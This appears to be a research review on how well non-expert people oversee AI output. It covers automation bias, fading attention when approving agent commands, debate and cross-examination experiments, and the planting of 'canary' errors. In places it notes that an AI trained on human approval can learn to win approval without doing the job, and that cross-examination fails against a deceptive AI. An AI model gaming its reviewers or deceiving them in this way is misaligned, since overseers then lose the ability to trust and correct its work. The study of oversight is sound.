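A reviewer who can't do the task well may also be unable to tell when to overrule the AI. The best-known evidence for this is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. This second gap was small, at 0.23 standard deviations.

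The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the two together did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people did two tasks with an AI that was 73% accurate at both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time. With the AI they were right 69% of the time, which was worse than the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust themselves. If so, non-expert reviewers will be worse than experts at deciding when to overrule the AI, however diligent they are.

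Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies, read them and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone. In the much smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The confidence intervals of the old and new estimates overlap a good deal, so the gap hasn't clearly grown. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, but the two analyses share almost no studies and still agree in direction, which is reassuring.

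Doctors also make mistakes when they review AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two randomised trials in which doctors did better with AI than without it, but not reliably better than the AI alone.

These results may underestimate what reviewers could learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical experiment had a single session, no practice and no feedback about who had been right. Only 10 papers included feedback. When the AI explained its answers, human–AI combinations did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone if people got no feedback, and 0.30 better if they did, though the second figure is very uncertain. No experiment randomly assigned feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap.

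A reviewer who makes the typical answer slightly worse might still be worth having if they stop the rare answer that would do serious harm. The pooled results measure average accuracy, so they can't show how often reviewers stop such answers.

### Accepting the answer because the AI is usually right

Psychologists call relying too much on a machine's output "automation bias." *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two errors this bias causes: following wrong advice and missing problems the machine didn't flag. In a 1999 flight simulation described in *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), people whose automated aid sometimes failed to raise an alert missed 41% of the problems, compared with 3% for people without an aid.

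Wrong AI advice can mislead even specialists, whose knowledge only partly protects them. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI rating that was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), wrong advice cut the share of correct readings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

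In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts switched from a correct judgment to a wrong one on the AI's advice in only 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. That figure understates how often wrong advice misled them, because the 560 include cases where the AI was right and cases where the expert was already wrong. Measured the same way, Chanda's doctors made harmful changes in only 23 of 736 decisions (3%), although they abandoned about a third of their correct answers when the AI was wrong. Time pressure made the pathologists' errors larger but didn't make them switch more often, which is some evidence that deference isn't just a result of rushing.

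Laypeople also defer to AI. In the five experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants almost stopped saying "I don't know" once they had access to AI advice, even though the advice was usually wrong. They gave more wrong answers and felt more confident about them. When the researchers paid for accuracy, participants consulted the AI less and answered more accurately, but they still said "I don't know" less often than they should have.

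Other experiments have found much less deference. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. About a third decided alone. Another third got recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest used a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

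Both systems influenced the professionals equally, but only slightly. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. This still changed the outcome. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, while those who used the generic AI favoured men.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals were averse to algorithms rather than prone to automation bias, and overrode the AI to suit their own preferences. That would be a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence in a way that favours what one already believes. But in their own analysis, personal preferences influenced choices about as much with AI as without it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a warning didn't stop people from being swayed than that they used the AI to confirm their prejudices.

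An American hiring experiment had a very different result. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview, with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased (HRD, *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*). They followed biased recommendations 90% of the time, according to Norton (2026), *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. The design may explain much of the difference. Four of the five candidates were equally qualified, so a participant who followed the AI never had to pass over a better candidate.

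Deferring to the AI isn't always a mistake, either. Most of the European professionals would have earned more in the experiment by following the AI every time, because it predicted the applicants' performance better than they did. But following the generic AI would also have led them to discriminate more. A reviewer who defers can therefore make better decisions on average and still fail to prevent the discrimination the organisation wanted a person there to prevent.

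### Losing concentration

Attention fades when people watch for something that rarely happens. In experiments around 1950, Norman Mackworth had people monitor a display for occasional signals, and within half an hour they became much worse at spotting them.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked the user before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users approve requests without reading them. To test whether people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in the session, but only about 5% refused when it came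 after 50 or more other requests.

The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fading attention, because the testers can't have forgotten what a dangerous command looks like. But five in six approved the command even early on. They may have skimmed it or failed to understand it, or they may not have cared much because the computer wasn't theirs. Anthropic's figures don't separate these explanations. The company also had an interest in human review looking bad, because it published the figures to justify replacing most requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

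Users do refuse larger requests. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. This suggests that they read plans more carefully than commands, although the figure doesn't measure vigilance, since people may reject a safe plan because they want something else.

Over longer periods, reviewers also approve more of what agents write. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' proposed changes to public software projects in 2025. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments per review fell by 22%. In the same projects, approval of changes written by people fell over that period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found that the size of the changes didn't explain the trend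 either.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of code quality. The agents received updates during the year. If their code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it and had less to comment on.

Attention might fade much faster than this. In Dissanayake's experiment, participants fixed half of the hidden faults when the previous task had ended in an obvious failure. A second group, who had done one trouble-free task since the failure, fixed only 1 of 11, though this group had only six people.

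### What experienced users do differently

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer individual actions than new users and interrupt more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. New users interrupted 5% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping), while experienced users interrupted around 9%.

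Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. That may be right, but the most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Someone who steps in to correct a misunderstanding won't necessarily notice a dangerous command. People who keep using a coding agent for 750 sessions probably also differ from those who give up after 10, so experience may not have changed their behaviour.

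Many users have stopped checking individual commands. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approve some commands automatically, and nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to allow almost any command. They never see the requests that these rules approve, so reading requests more carefully would not solve the problem.

### Which mistakes can a shorter procedure fix?

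A shorter procedure is best at preventing skipped steps. Reviewers who skip a check because it takes ten minutes may do one that takes two. A shorter procedure also helps reviewers who have so much to check that they check all of it badly.

When reviewers lack the knowledge to judge a case, someone else has to build that knowledge into the questions, as dispatchers do to identify gasping, or take over the case. In the programming experiment, an instruction to test a particular unusual input would probably have helped more than general advice to be careful. But whoever wrote the instruction would have had to foresee the fault, and the faults differed a great deal. Participants fixed one 75% of the time and another only 8%.

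Feedback about where the AI tends to go wrong could give reviewers who defer to it a reason to disagree, but the professionals in Gaudeul's study complained that they received no such feedback. Reviewers also rely on the AI less if they decide before seeing its answer, according to *Trusting the Tool*, but that makes the procedure longer. Some deference comes from fear rather than judgment, and only the reviewer's employer can fix that. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), points out that people may not dare to override a system in case it turns out to have been right.

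How quickly reviewers' attention fades depends more on how many decisions they make than on how many steps each decision has, so even a two-step check is tedious the fiftieth time. It therefore makes more sense to cut the number of requests, as Anthropic did, or to rotate reviewers and recheck long runs of approvals, as Yu and colleagues suggest, than to shorten each check.

### Judging, approving and watching

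The evidence suggests that people who judge answers make mistakes mainly because they lack knowledge or defer to the AI. The doctors in Chanda's study examined the sources and were still misled, and the pathologists deferred just as often without time pressure. The programmers' improvement after feedback suggests that skipped checks also matter. But most of this evidence comes from people with relevant training. None of these studies measures how common each kind of mistake is among laypeople who rate answers they couldn't have written, such as the paid raters who help train language models.

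When people who can read the commands approve an AI's actions, their main problem is probably skipped checks and fading attention. This could be quite different for people with no programming background, who gain little from reading a command carefully. Anthropic gives no breakdown of its testers by skill. It would be fairly easy to get one by showing testers the dangerous command again afterwards, with no other task, and asking whether they would allow it. Those who refused it this time would have had the knowledge to refuse it the first time.

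Which mistakes non-experts make while watching a running AI system is mostly guesswork. Mackworth's results suggest that attention is the main weakness, but his observers knew what signal to look for, and a person watching an AI agent often doesn't. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) is one of the few experiments on this task. Participants supervised an agent that operated websites, letting a playback continue if they approved and skipping if they disagreed. Each person supervised only eight tasks, so the experiment can't show whether they would still be paying attention after an afternoon. By January 2026, about one in a thousand of Claude Code's turns lasted more than 45 minutes, longer than it took Mackworth's observers to start missing more signals. Nobody appears to have planted faults in stretches of work that long and counted how many the person watching caught.

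## Have simple procedures helped non-experts catch AI errors?

Mostly they haven't, at least compared with accepting what the AI says. In the closest test so far, a list of suggested checks did not change how often lay reviewers got the right answer. Results have been better with debates between two AI systems and in tasks where the reviewer has the evidence at hand. But these trials mostly gave reviewers something extra to do or read, whereas the CPR argument is for giving them less.

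### The standard to beat

A reviewer who accepts every answer spends no time and is exactly as accurate as the AI. To do better, a reviewer has to correct more errors than they introduce. If the AI is right 75% of the time, right answers outnumber wrong ones three to one, so a reviewer who rejects 10% of the right answers has to correct more than 30% of the wrong ones. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who rejects only 5% of the right answers has to correct more than 95% of the wrong ones.

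The standard therefore gets harder to meet as AI improves. It ignores how serious each mistake is, but it is still a useful test because people can be more accurate with an aid than without one, yet less accurate than if they had deferred to the AI.

### A list of checks for a 20-minute search

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom 48 difficult questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Few participants had worked or trained in law or medicine.

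For each question, participants first moved a slider to show how likely they thought each answer was. They then read an answer from GPT-4 with its reasoning, knowing that the AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 75% of the questions. Participants adjusted the slider, searched the web for about 20 minutes without using AI chatbots, and gave a final estimate.

Half of them, chosen at random, also got guidelines for their search. GPT-4 had written these as six questions, ranked by priority, to help people check its own answer. One Lojban problem was to choose the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" from two sentences that differed by a single word. The top guidelines were to look up the two differing words, which is a good check for someone who knows no Lojban.

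The guidelines didn't help overall. Participants who had them got 73% right, compared with 74% for those who didn't (P=0.19), and simply deferring every time would have scored 75%. The researchers designed the experiment to detect a gain of about 8 percentage points, but scores varied so little between participants that even a gain of more than about 2 points is unlikely.

Both groups were more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. One participant found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right. This confirmation bias is hard for laypeople to avoid because, if they don't know the law of evidence, they may not recognise a contradiction when they read one.

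The searches helped somewhat, since participants' confidence rose less when the AI was wrong than when it was right. But the guidelines seem to have reduced this benefit. Participants who had them became less confident in the AI's right answers than those who didn't, and just as confident in its wrong ones.

The quality of the guidelines probably explains part of this. For the 12 questions that the AI got wrong, experts judged that on average only 39% of the guidelines were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among those that GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. An AI that can't locate its mistake can't reliably write a question that exposes it, whereas the dispatchers' question about breathing came from experts who knew about gasping.

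The longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), describes two waves of participants. The first 67 had to keep checking for the full 20 minutes even if they had made up their minds, and they did slightly worse with the guidelines (72%) than without them (74%, P=0.027). The other 39 could stop early and earned $15 for each right answer, and the guidelines made no clear difference to their results (75% with, 74% without). The researchers hadn't planned to compare the waves, so the worse result in the first may be due to chance. But participants in the second wave also grew more confident in wrong answers, so a lack of effort is unlikely to be the main problem.

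Ten more people answered the questions with web searches but no AI. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more, from 50% to 90%. The best two did better than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, and two others did worse than nearly all of them. The group was tiny and the study didn't assign people to it at random, but the results suggest that seeing the AI's answer pulled everyone's score towards 75%, which would help people who were weak at research and hold back those who were good at it.

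This experiment is weak evidence against short procedures, because it didn't test one. Both groups had about 20 minutes, and one group had six extra questions to consider in that time. In CPR terms, the researchers added steps to the full method. A single well-chosen check might have done better than either version.

This result is stronger evidence against the idea that skipped steps are the main problem. Participants recorded their screens, so we know that most of them did search. They still became surer of wrong answers because they lacked the knowledge to interpret what they found.

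The setting limits how far the result applies. The AI was a 2023 version of GPT-4, and current systems make fewer mistakes, which are probably harder to spot. There were only two options, so a reviewer who rejected the wrong answer was left with the right one, which in most real work they would still have to find. On the other hand, everyday claims are often easier to check than these questions, many of which the researchers rewrote so that nobody could find the answer by pasting the question into a search engine.

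### Questioning the AI and reading both sides

Before the main experiment, Recchia's team ran a smaller study with 192 people recruited online. Each person answered four questions on the same subjects, first alone and then after chatting with an older model, GPT-3.5. Participants weren't allowed to look anything up, but the researchers suggested ways to cross-examine the AI, such as asking it for specific facts and then restarting the conversation to see whether it contradicted itself.

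Participants got 55% of questions right alone and 69% after chatting with the AI. The AI scored 75% by itself, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. Before chatting, a second group also read arguments the AI had written for each of the two possible answers. They got 73% right, which isn't significantly different from the AI's 75%.

The figures in the longer version show that participants lost more by rejecting the AI's right answers than they gained by correcting its wrong ones. Each participant faced exactly one question that the AI had got wrong when the researchers asked it beforehand. Across both groups, participants answered 72 of those 192 questions correctly, or 38%. Since they got 71% right overall, they must have rejected roughly 100 of the AI's 576 right answers, or 18%. At that rate, they would have needed to correct more than half of the wrong answers just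 to match the AI, because it gave three right answers for every wrong one.

The 72 successes slightly overstate how well participants did, because in 20 of them the AI gave the right answer during the chat, so the participant had nothing to correct. In 40 others, participants caught the AI contradicting itself or pieced together the answer from its replies. Cross-examination therefore works sometimes, but it would presumably fail with an AI that is wrong without contradicting itself, or one that is trying to deceive.

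Arguments for both sides are the most promising method in either study. They improved accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong (P<0.001), and the researchers found no matching loss on the others. Presenting both sides makes sense as a remedy for confirmation bias, because the reviewer has to read the case for the other answer before choosing one. But Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, and in the main experiment they tested guidelines instead of opposing arguments.

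### An earlier success

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had better results in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* when they let people question an AI freely. One group answered questions from school, university and professional exams. Another answered questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the whole story.

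On the exam questions, people and the AI each got 57% right alone, and people using the AI got 75%. On the stories, people got 49% right alone, the AI got 59%, and people using the AI got 77%. Better prompting raised the AI's own scores to 66% and 67%, but people using the AI were still about 10 points ahead, so they did clearly better than they would have by simply accepting its answers.

The study was also very small. Each group had five people, and the researchers removed one from each because that person had beaten the AI without help. They told participants the right answer after every question, which nobody can do for a real reviewer. This feedback may not have mattered much, since accuracy barely improved from the first half of the questions to the second.

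Participants thought that cross-examining the AI had helped them, but Recchia and colleagues found reason in the transcripts to doubt this for the exam questions. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they didn't, and they did best when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger AI gave the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered for themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the AI's.

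A rough calculation shows how well that strategy can work. Each exam question had four options, so if people either knew the answer or guessed blindly, they would have to know 43% of the answers to score 57% alone. If they answered those themselves and accepted the AI's answer to the rest, and the AI was right on 57% of the rest, they would score 76%. That is almost exactly what they did score, and they could have reached it without catching any mistakes by questioning the AI.

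The calculated figure is probably too high, because questions that people can't answer tend to be harder for the AI too. The message counts are also weak evidence, because people may ask more about hard questions, which they are more likely to get wrong. So the strategy may account for part of the gain, and cross-examination for some of the rest.

Whatever its share, this strategy won't last as a method of oversight, because it depends on people knowing things that the AI gets wrong, and there are fewer of those as AI improves. It also doesn't help reviewers when the wrong answer is outside their own knowledge, which is the case that matters most here.

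The results with the stories are more encouraging. Participants who hadn't read a story couldn't already know the answers, and the number of messages they sent had no clear relation to their accuracy. Some asked the AI for a quotation containing the answer and then looked for it in the text, or searched the story for a word the AI had mentioned. Both checks take seconds and require no expert knowledge.

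Looking up a quotation works less well if the reader can't tell whether it supports the answer, as happened to some of the dermatology doctors who checked an AI's sources. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five experiments with 731 people, in which an AI's explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task alone.

### Letting two AI systems argue

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges which is right. Debate is more complicated to run, but the judge may only have to read a page of text. Each side has a reason to point out the other's mistakes, which gives the judge some of the knowledge they lack.

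Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people in the United States to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. AI debates raised their accuracy from 63% to 70%. When a single AI adviser argued for one side, accuracy fell from 61% to 60%. The advantage of debate over the single adviser was large among people with mainstream views, but among sceptics it was small enough to be due to chance.

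The researchers deliberately made the single adviser unreliable by telling it which side to argue for, and about half the time this was the wrong side. When it argued against people who had been right, only 49% of them kept their answer. Debate seems to protect people from a persuasive adviser that is wrong, but we can't tell from this whether debate works better than accepting the answer of an AI meant to give the correct one.

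*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments with 507 people. Participants read debates about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% (P=0.028), while a single adviser again did not improve it.

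A score of 58% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started lower than the others, which began at around 50%, so some of its gain could be due to a first score that was low by chance. Another group rose from 52% to 63% after reading debates, which makes chance less likely to explain the whole gain, although this second result wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests.

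Carro and colleagues also tried combining several people's judgments. When they counted people's separate votes after a debate and gave more weight to confident ones, the groups' accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. Discussing the debate with one another added nothing to what people had gained from reading it. Adding a reviewer who votes independently may therefore help more than giving the first reviewer an extra step.

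None of these results beats simply accepting an AI's answers. Carro and colleagues gave much the same questions to five other AI models, which answered 85% to 93% of them correctly before seeing any debate. Anyone who had copied one of those models' answers would have scored far higher than the people who read the debates. The table compares these results with the earlier ones.

| Aid | People alone | AI alone | People with the aid |
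|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines for a web search | 73% | 75% | 73% |
| Chat plus arguments for both sides | 55% | 75% | 73% |
| Free chat, exam questions | 57% | 57% to 66% | 75% |
| Free chat, stories | 49% | 59% to 67% | 77% |
| Debate, science and technology | 41% | 85% to 93% | 58% |

This comparison is a little unfair to the debate method, which is meant to help when people can't trust an AI to give its honest best answer. Copying the AI's answer offers no protection in that case. But most reviewers now face an AI that usually tries to give the right answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a scalable oversight method helped human judges do better than consulting a leading AI model that chose its own answer.

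### When the judge is an AI

Many studies of debate use a weaker AI model as the judge, because this is cheaper than paying people. Their results shouldn't count as evidence about lay reviewers. In Rahman's experiments, AI judges given human-like backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70% for human judges. When a standard AI judge saw the same debates as a person, the two agreed only 68% of the time.

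The difference was reversed in Carro's experiments, where debate helped people but most of the AI judges gained little, and one small model fell from 72% to 48%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether debate lets a weaker judge give better feedback for training a stronger model. Debate could be useful for that without helping an office worker decide whether to accept an answer.

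### Critique tools and rating templates

An alternative to debate is a tool that points out possible faults to reviewers. *ExCritique* (2026) describes one for finding bad explanations among many that an AI has written. In a controlled study, participants found more problems with it than with a simpler tool, even in a short, timed task. The tool is for researchers and practitioners, so laypeople might not benefit as much. Because the study compared two tools with each other, it can't show whether either one works better than simply deferring to the AI.

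Templates and rubrics are closer to a short procedure, because they tell raters what to look at and how to score it. They could easily make raters agree more, since everyone looks at the same points. But if the rubric leaves out a fault, raters can agree on a wrong answer, so measuring agreement is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy.

People may also dislike rigid forms. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) first had people write critiques using fixed templates. It dropped the templates after people complained that they were inflexible and created unnecessary work, and recommended a loose pattern instead. The critique had to give a verdict, support it with evidence, and concentrate on the errors that affected it, but could ignore minor ones. This procedure is arguably shorter, although the complaints show only that people preferred it.

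### Deciding before seeing the answer

Some designers ask reviewers to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's, expecting that people who have already thought about a problem will be less likely to accept a bad answer. Bowman and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and others, in which people working with an AI did worse when they saw its answer and reasoning before they could try the problem.

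The evidence is mixed. According to *AI Watchdog*, measures that interrupt automatic acceptance of AI advice, such as deciding before seeing it, have reduced overreliance in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations have. But three such measures failed in an experiment where 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were at risk of becoming violent. They were least useful for people who don't enjoy thinking hard, who may need them most.

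Everyone in both of Recchia's experiments gave an estimate before seeing the AI's answer, but many still accepted wrong answers. No group saw the AI's answer straight away, so estimating first may have helped somewhat, but it clearly wasn't enough. A person who knows nothing about surgery has only a guess to compare with the AI's answer, and little reason to stick to that guess.

Deciding first can also make overall results worse. Reviewers who rely less on the AI will catch more of its mistakes but also reject more of its right answers. If the AI is much better than they are, the second effect can easily be larger. Less overreliance therefore doesn't by itself show that reviewers did better than they would have by always accepting the AI's answer.

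### Asking one question about the AI's plan

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial most like a test of a short procedure. The researchers gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. For each task, participants saw the AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps.

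Before giving their final verdict, one group had to pick a step in the plan and say what the AI had assumed. Another group had to name the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

People who answered the question about assumptions were the most accurate, and they missed significantly fewer errors than people who answered the what-if question. Answering both questions was no better than answering the assumptions question alone. Participants rated the what-if question as more helpful, so asking reviewers which aid they like is a bad way to choose one.

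These results don't support a short procedure, because the assumptions question didn't also do significantly better than no question at all. A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, seems to show that the assumptions question made people less accurate than no question (odds ratio 0.45, P=0.002).

That second analysis also suggests that people did better on tasks with errors than on tasks without them, but the raw results show the opposite. This could happen if the analysis counted inaccurate answers instead of accurate ones. If so, asking the assumptions question did work much better than asking no question. Ghosh and colleagues don't explain the reversal, so neither reading is safe to rely on.

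The experiment also provides little evidence about plain deference. With errors in three of the five plans, someone who accepted everything would have been right only 40% of the time, and few people would keep using an AI that unreliable. The same question might have a very different effect when only one plan in fifty is faulty, because reviewers would have many more chances to reject a good plan and far fewer to catch a bad one.

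## Where does the comparison with CPR fail?

The comparison fails most seriously on two points. First, a bystander who does nothing leaves the patient to die, but an office worker who accepts an AI system's answer unchecked usually gets a right one, so a short review has much less room to improve the result. Second, developers train AI systems on people's approval, and a system can learn to win approval without doing the job, while a heart doesn't change in response to the CPR protocol. How much the other differences matter depends on the task.

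### Recognising the emergency

A dispatcher can decide that a heart has probably stopped by asking two questions, but no two questions can establish that an AI system's answer is wrong. Finding the fault is most of a reviewer's work. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, most people who missed a hidden fault were confident that their code was fine.

But dispatchers don't recognise cardiac arrest very precisely either. More than a third of the people screened in Rea's trial were not in arrest. The two questions are good enough because a false alarm does little harm, so the dispatcher can treat every doubtful case as an arrest. A rule for reviewers could work the same way if it depended on the kind of action the AI is about to take. A layperson can often tell whether a command deletes files, at least if the system describes it accurately, even when they can't tell whether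 the command is correct.

This helps much less with answers. A wrong drug dose looks like a right one, so a reviewer who treats every dose as suspect still has to ask someone else whether it is correct.

The AI system can sometimes help recognise which cases need a person. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that propose a set of possible answers, which contains the right one with a probability the designer chooses. If the set has only one answer, the system goes ahead with it. If it has several, a person picks one. In some tasks, people using such a system were more accurate when they could choose only from the set. The reviewer doesn't have to work out which cases are doubtful, but still has to know enough to choose. The probability is also guaranteed only if new cases resemble the ones the designers used to set the system up.

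### When a poor check is worse than none

Unlike badly performed CPR, a poor review of an AI system can make other people less careful. Bad CPR probably does little good, but an ambulance crew will drive just as fast if a bystander has started it.

In-Mind lists several reasons why a human reviewer reassures people. A patient may assume that the doctor who signed an AI system's diagnosis can explain it, took the patient's circumstances into account, could be persuaded to change it and will answer for any mistake. These assumptions may all be false. The doctor may understand the system no better than the patient does and may have no authority to change its decisions.

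In an invented example, an AI system writes 1,000 letters to customers, and 50 of them contain a serious error. The customers know that nobody has checked the letters, so they read carefully and spot 20 of the errors. The other 30 do damage. The company then adds a quick review, which catches 10 errors, and prints "checked by our staff" at the bottom of each letter. Customers now read less carefully and spot only 4 of the remaining 40 errors, so 36 do damage, which is 6 more than before the review was added.

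The studies behind In-Mind's argument show that people feel more comfortable when a human is involved, but not how much less carefully they then check for themselves, so the size of that effect is a guess.

Hospitals offer an example of how a check can survive as a formality. In the children's wards described in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, two nurses had to sign for each medicine. The observers judged the second check "performative at best". One nurse asked why she should repeat the whole process when the dose hadn't changed in three shifts. Another said the children's service had refused to drop the requirement for oral medicines, although it wasn't required by law.

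False assurance comes from what people believe about a check, so an organisation can reduce it by stating exactly what the reviewer looked at. A poor check is also less dangerous when the AI system must wait for approval. If an agent can't send an email until somebody agrees, a reviewer who refuses whenever they are unsure causes only delay. Doing nothing is then safe, unlike in a cardiac arrest.

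### What the short version leaves out

Compression-only CPR leaves out rescue breaths, which add little in the first minutes after most adult cardiac arrests. In AI review, the obvious step to leave out is working out the answer independently, because it is slow, but that may be how reviewers catch the errors.

Double-checking medicines in hospitals is a fairly close parallel to human review of AI. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of the research, reports that only about 1% of second checks were fully independent, even where nurses carried out more than 90% of the required checks. In most of the rest, the first nurse's words or behaviour had shown the second nurse what to expect, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors. A reviewer who begins by reading the AI system's answer is in much the same position as the second nurse. An organisation that shortens the review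 by dropping the independent part may be removing the most important step, whereas compression-only CPR keeps it.

However, independence may be of little use to people without experience. *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (2026) reports a randomised trial with simulated cases, in which checking independently helped experienced nurses detect more errors but didn't help nurses early in their careers. It also took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines. The researchers warn that people may make less effort when they know somebody else is checking too, and suggest that hospitals might do better to improve the single check.

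So a beginner may lose little by skipping the independent step, just as a bystander loses nothing by skipping a breath that wouldn't have reached the lungs. This supports choosing the short review over the long one, but it is weak support for reviewing at all, because if the beginner's careful check catches nothing extra, there is no reason to expect much from a quick one.

### Who comes to help?

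A bystander giving CPR has to keep blood moving for a few minutes until an ambulance crew takes over. A non-expert's short review of an AI's output could be a similar stopgap if an expert looked at the doubtful cases afterwards, but there may be no expert who can do better. Sterz and colleagues point out that developers build many AI systems to outperform human experts, and that organisations then appoint those same experts to supervise them.

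The number of experts able to help when a non-expert calls may also shrink. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's 1983 argument about automation to AI agents. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less able they are to step in when it fails. An ambulance crew gets practice from every call, whereas a programmer who leaves all the coding to an agent gets none. The paper recommends that organisations have people regularly do the work without AI. It is a position paper, and some of the evidence for lost skill comes from users' own accounts, so I would treat the loss of experts as a plausible risk.

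Someone more capable could judge most of what non-experts check today. A pharmacist can judge a drug dose, and a senior programmer can judge a command, but their time is expensive and they may not answer until tomorrow. This is less of a problem than in a cardiac arrest, because a paused command can wait a day, but it becomes more serious when the AI system does hundreds of things an hour and a large share of them look doubtful.

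Sometimes a test can check work that no person can judge. For example, running a program can show whether it produces the right output, even if nobody understands how it works. But many questions have no such test, so no better check follows the short review. A reviewer could still use the review to decide whether to go ahead at all, but it can't show that the answer is right.

### Counting the survivors

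Researchers could compare two sets of CPR instructions because hospitals record which patients leave alive. The people who write the instructions learn from thousands of cardiac arrests, even though a bystander learns almost nothing from a single one.

Organisations that review AI systems seldom have anything like this. Wrong answers that a reviewer has approved look the same in the records as right ones, so a company could use a worthless checklist for years without finding out. The records may even be misleading, because tired reviewers approve more answers. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a developer who counts approvals as successes will see the figures improve as the reviewing gets worse.

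An organisation can get some of this information by planting known errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call "canaries", among the real cases and counting how many the reviewers catch. Anthropic did this when it slipped a dangerous command into each tester's session. Auditors can also re-examine a sample of past approvals. Both methods measure less than a survival rate does, because planted errors include only the kinds somebody thought of, and auditors can miss the same faults as the reviewers. Still, lack of feedback is probably easier to reduce than the other problems, and it comes more from neglect than from anything special about AI.

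### Systems that learn to pass the check

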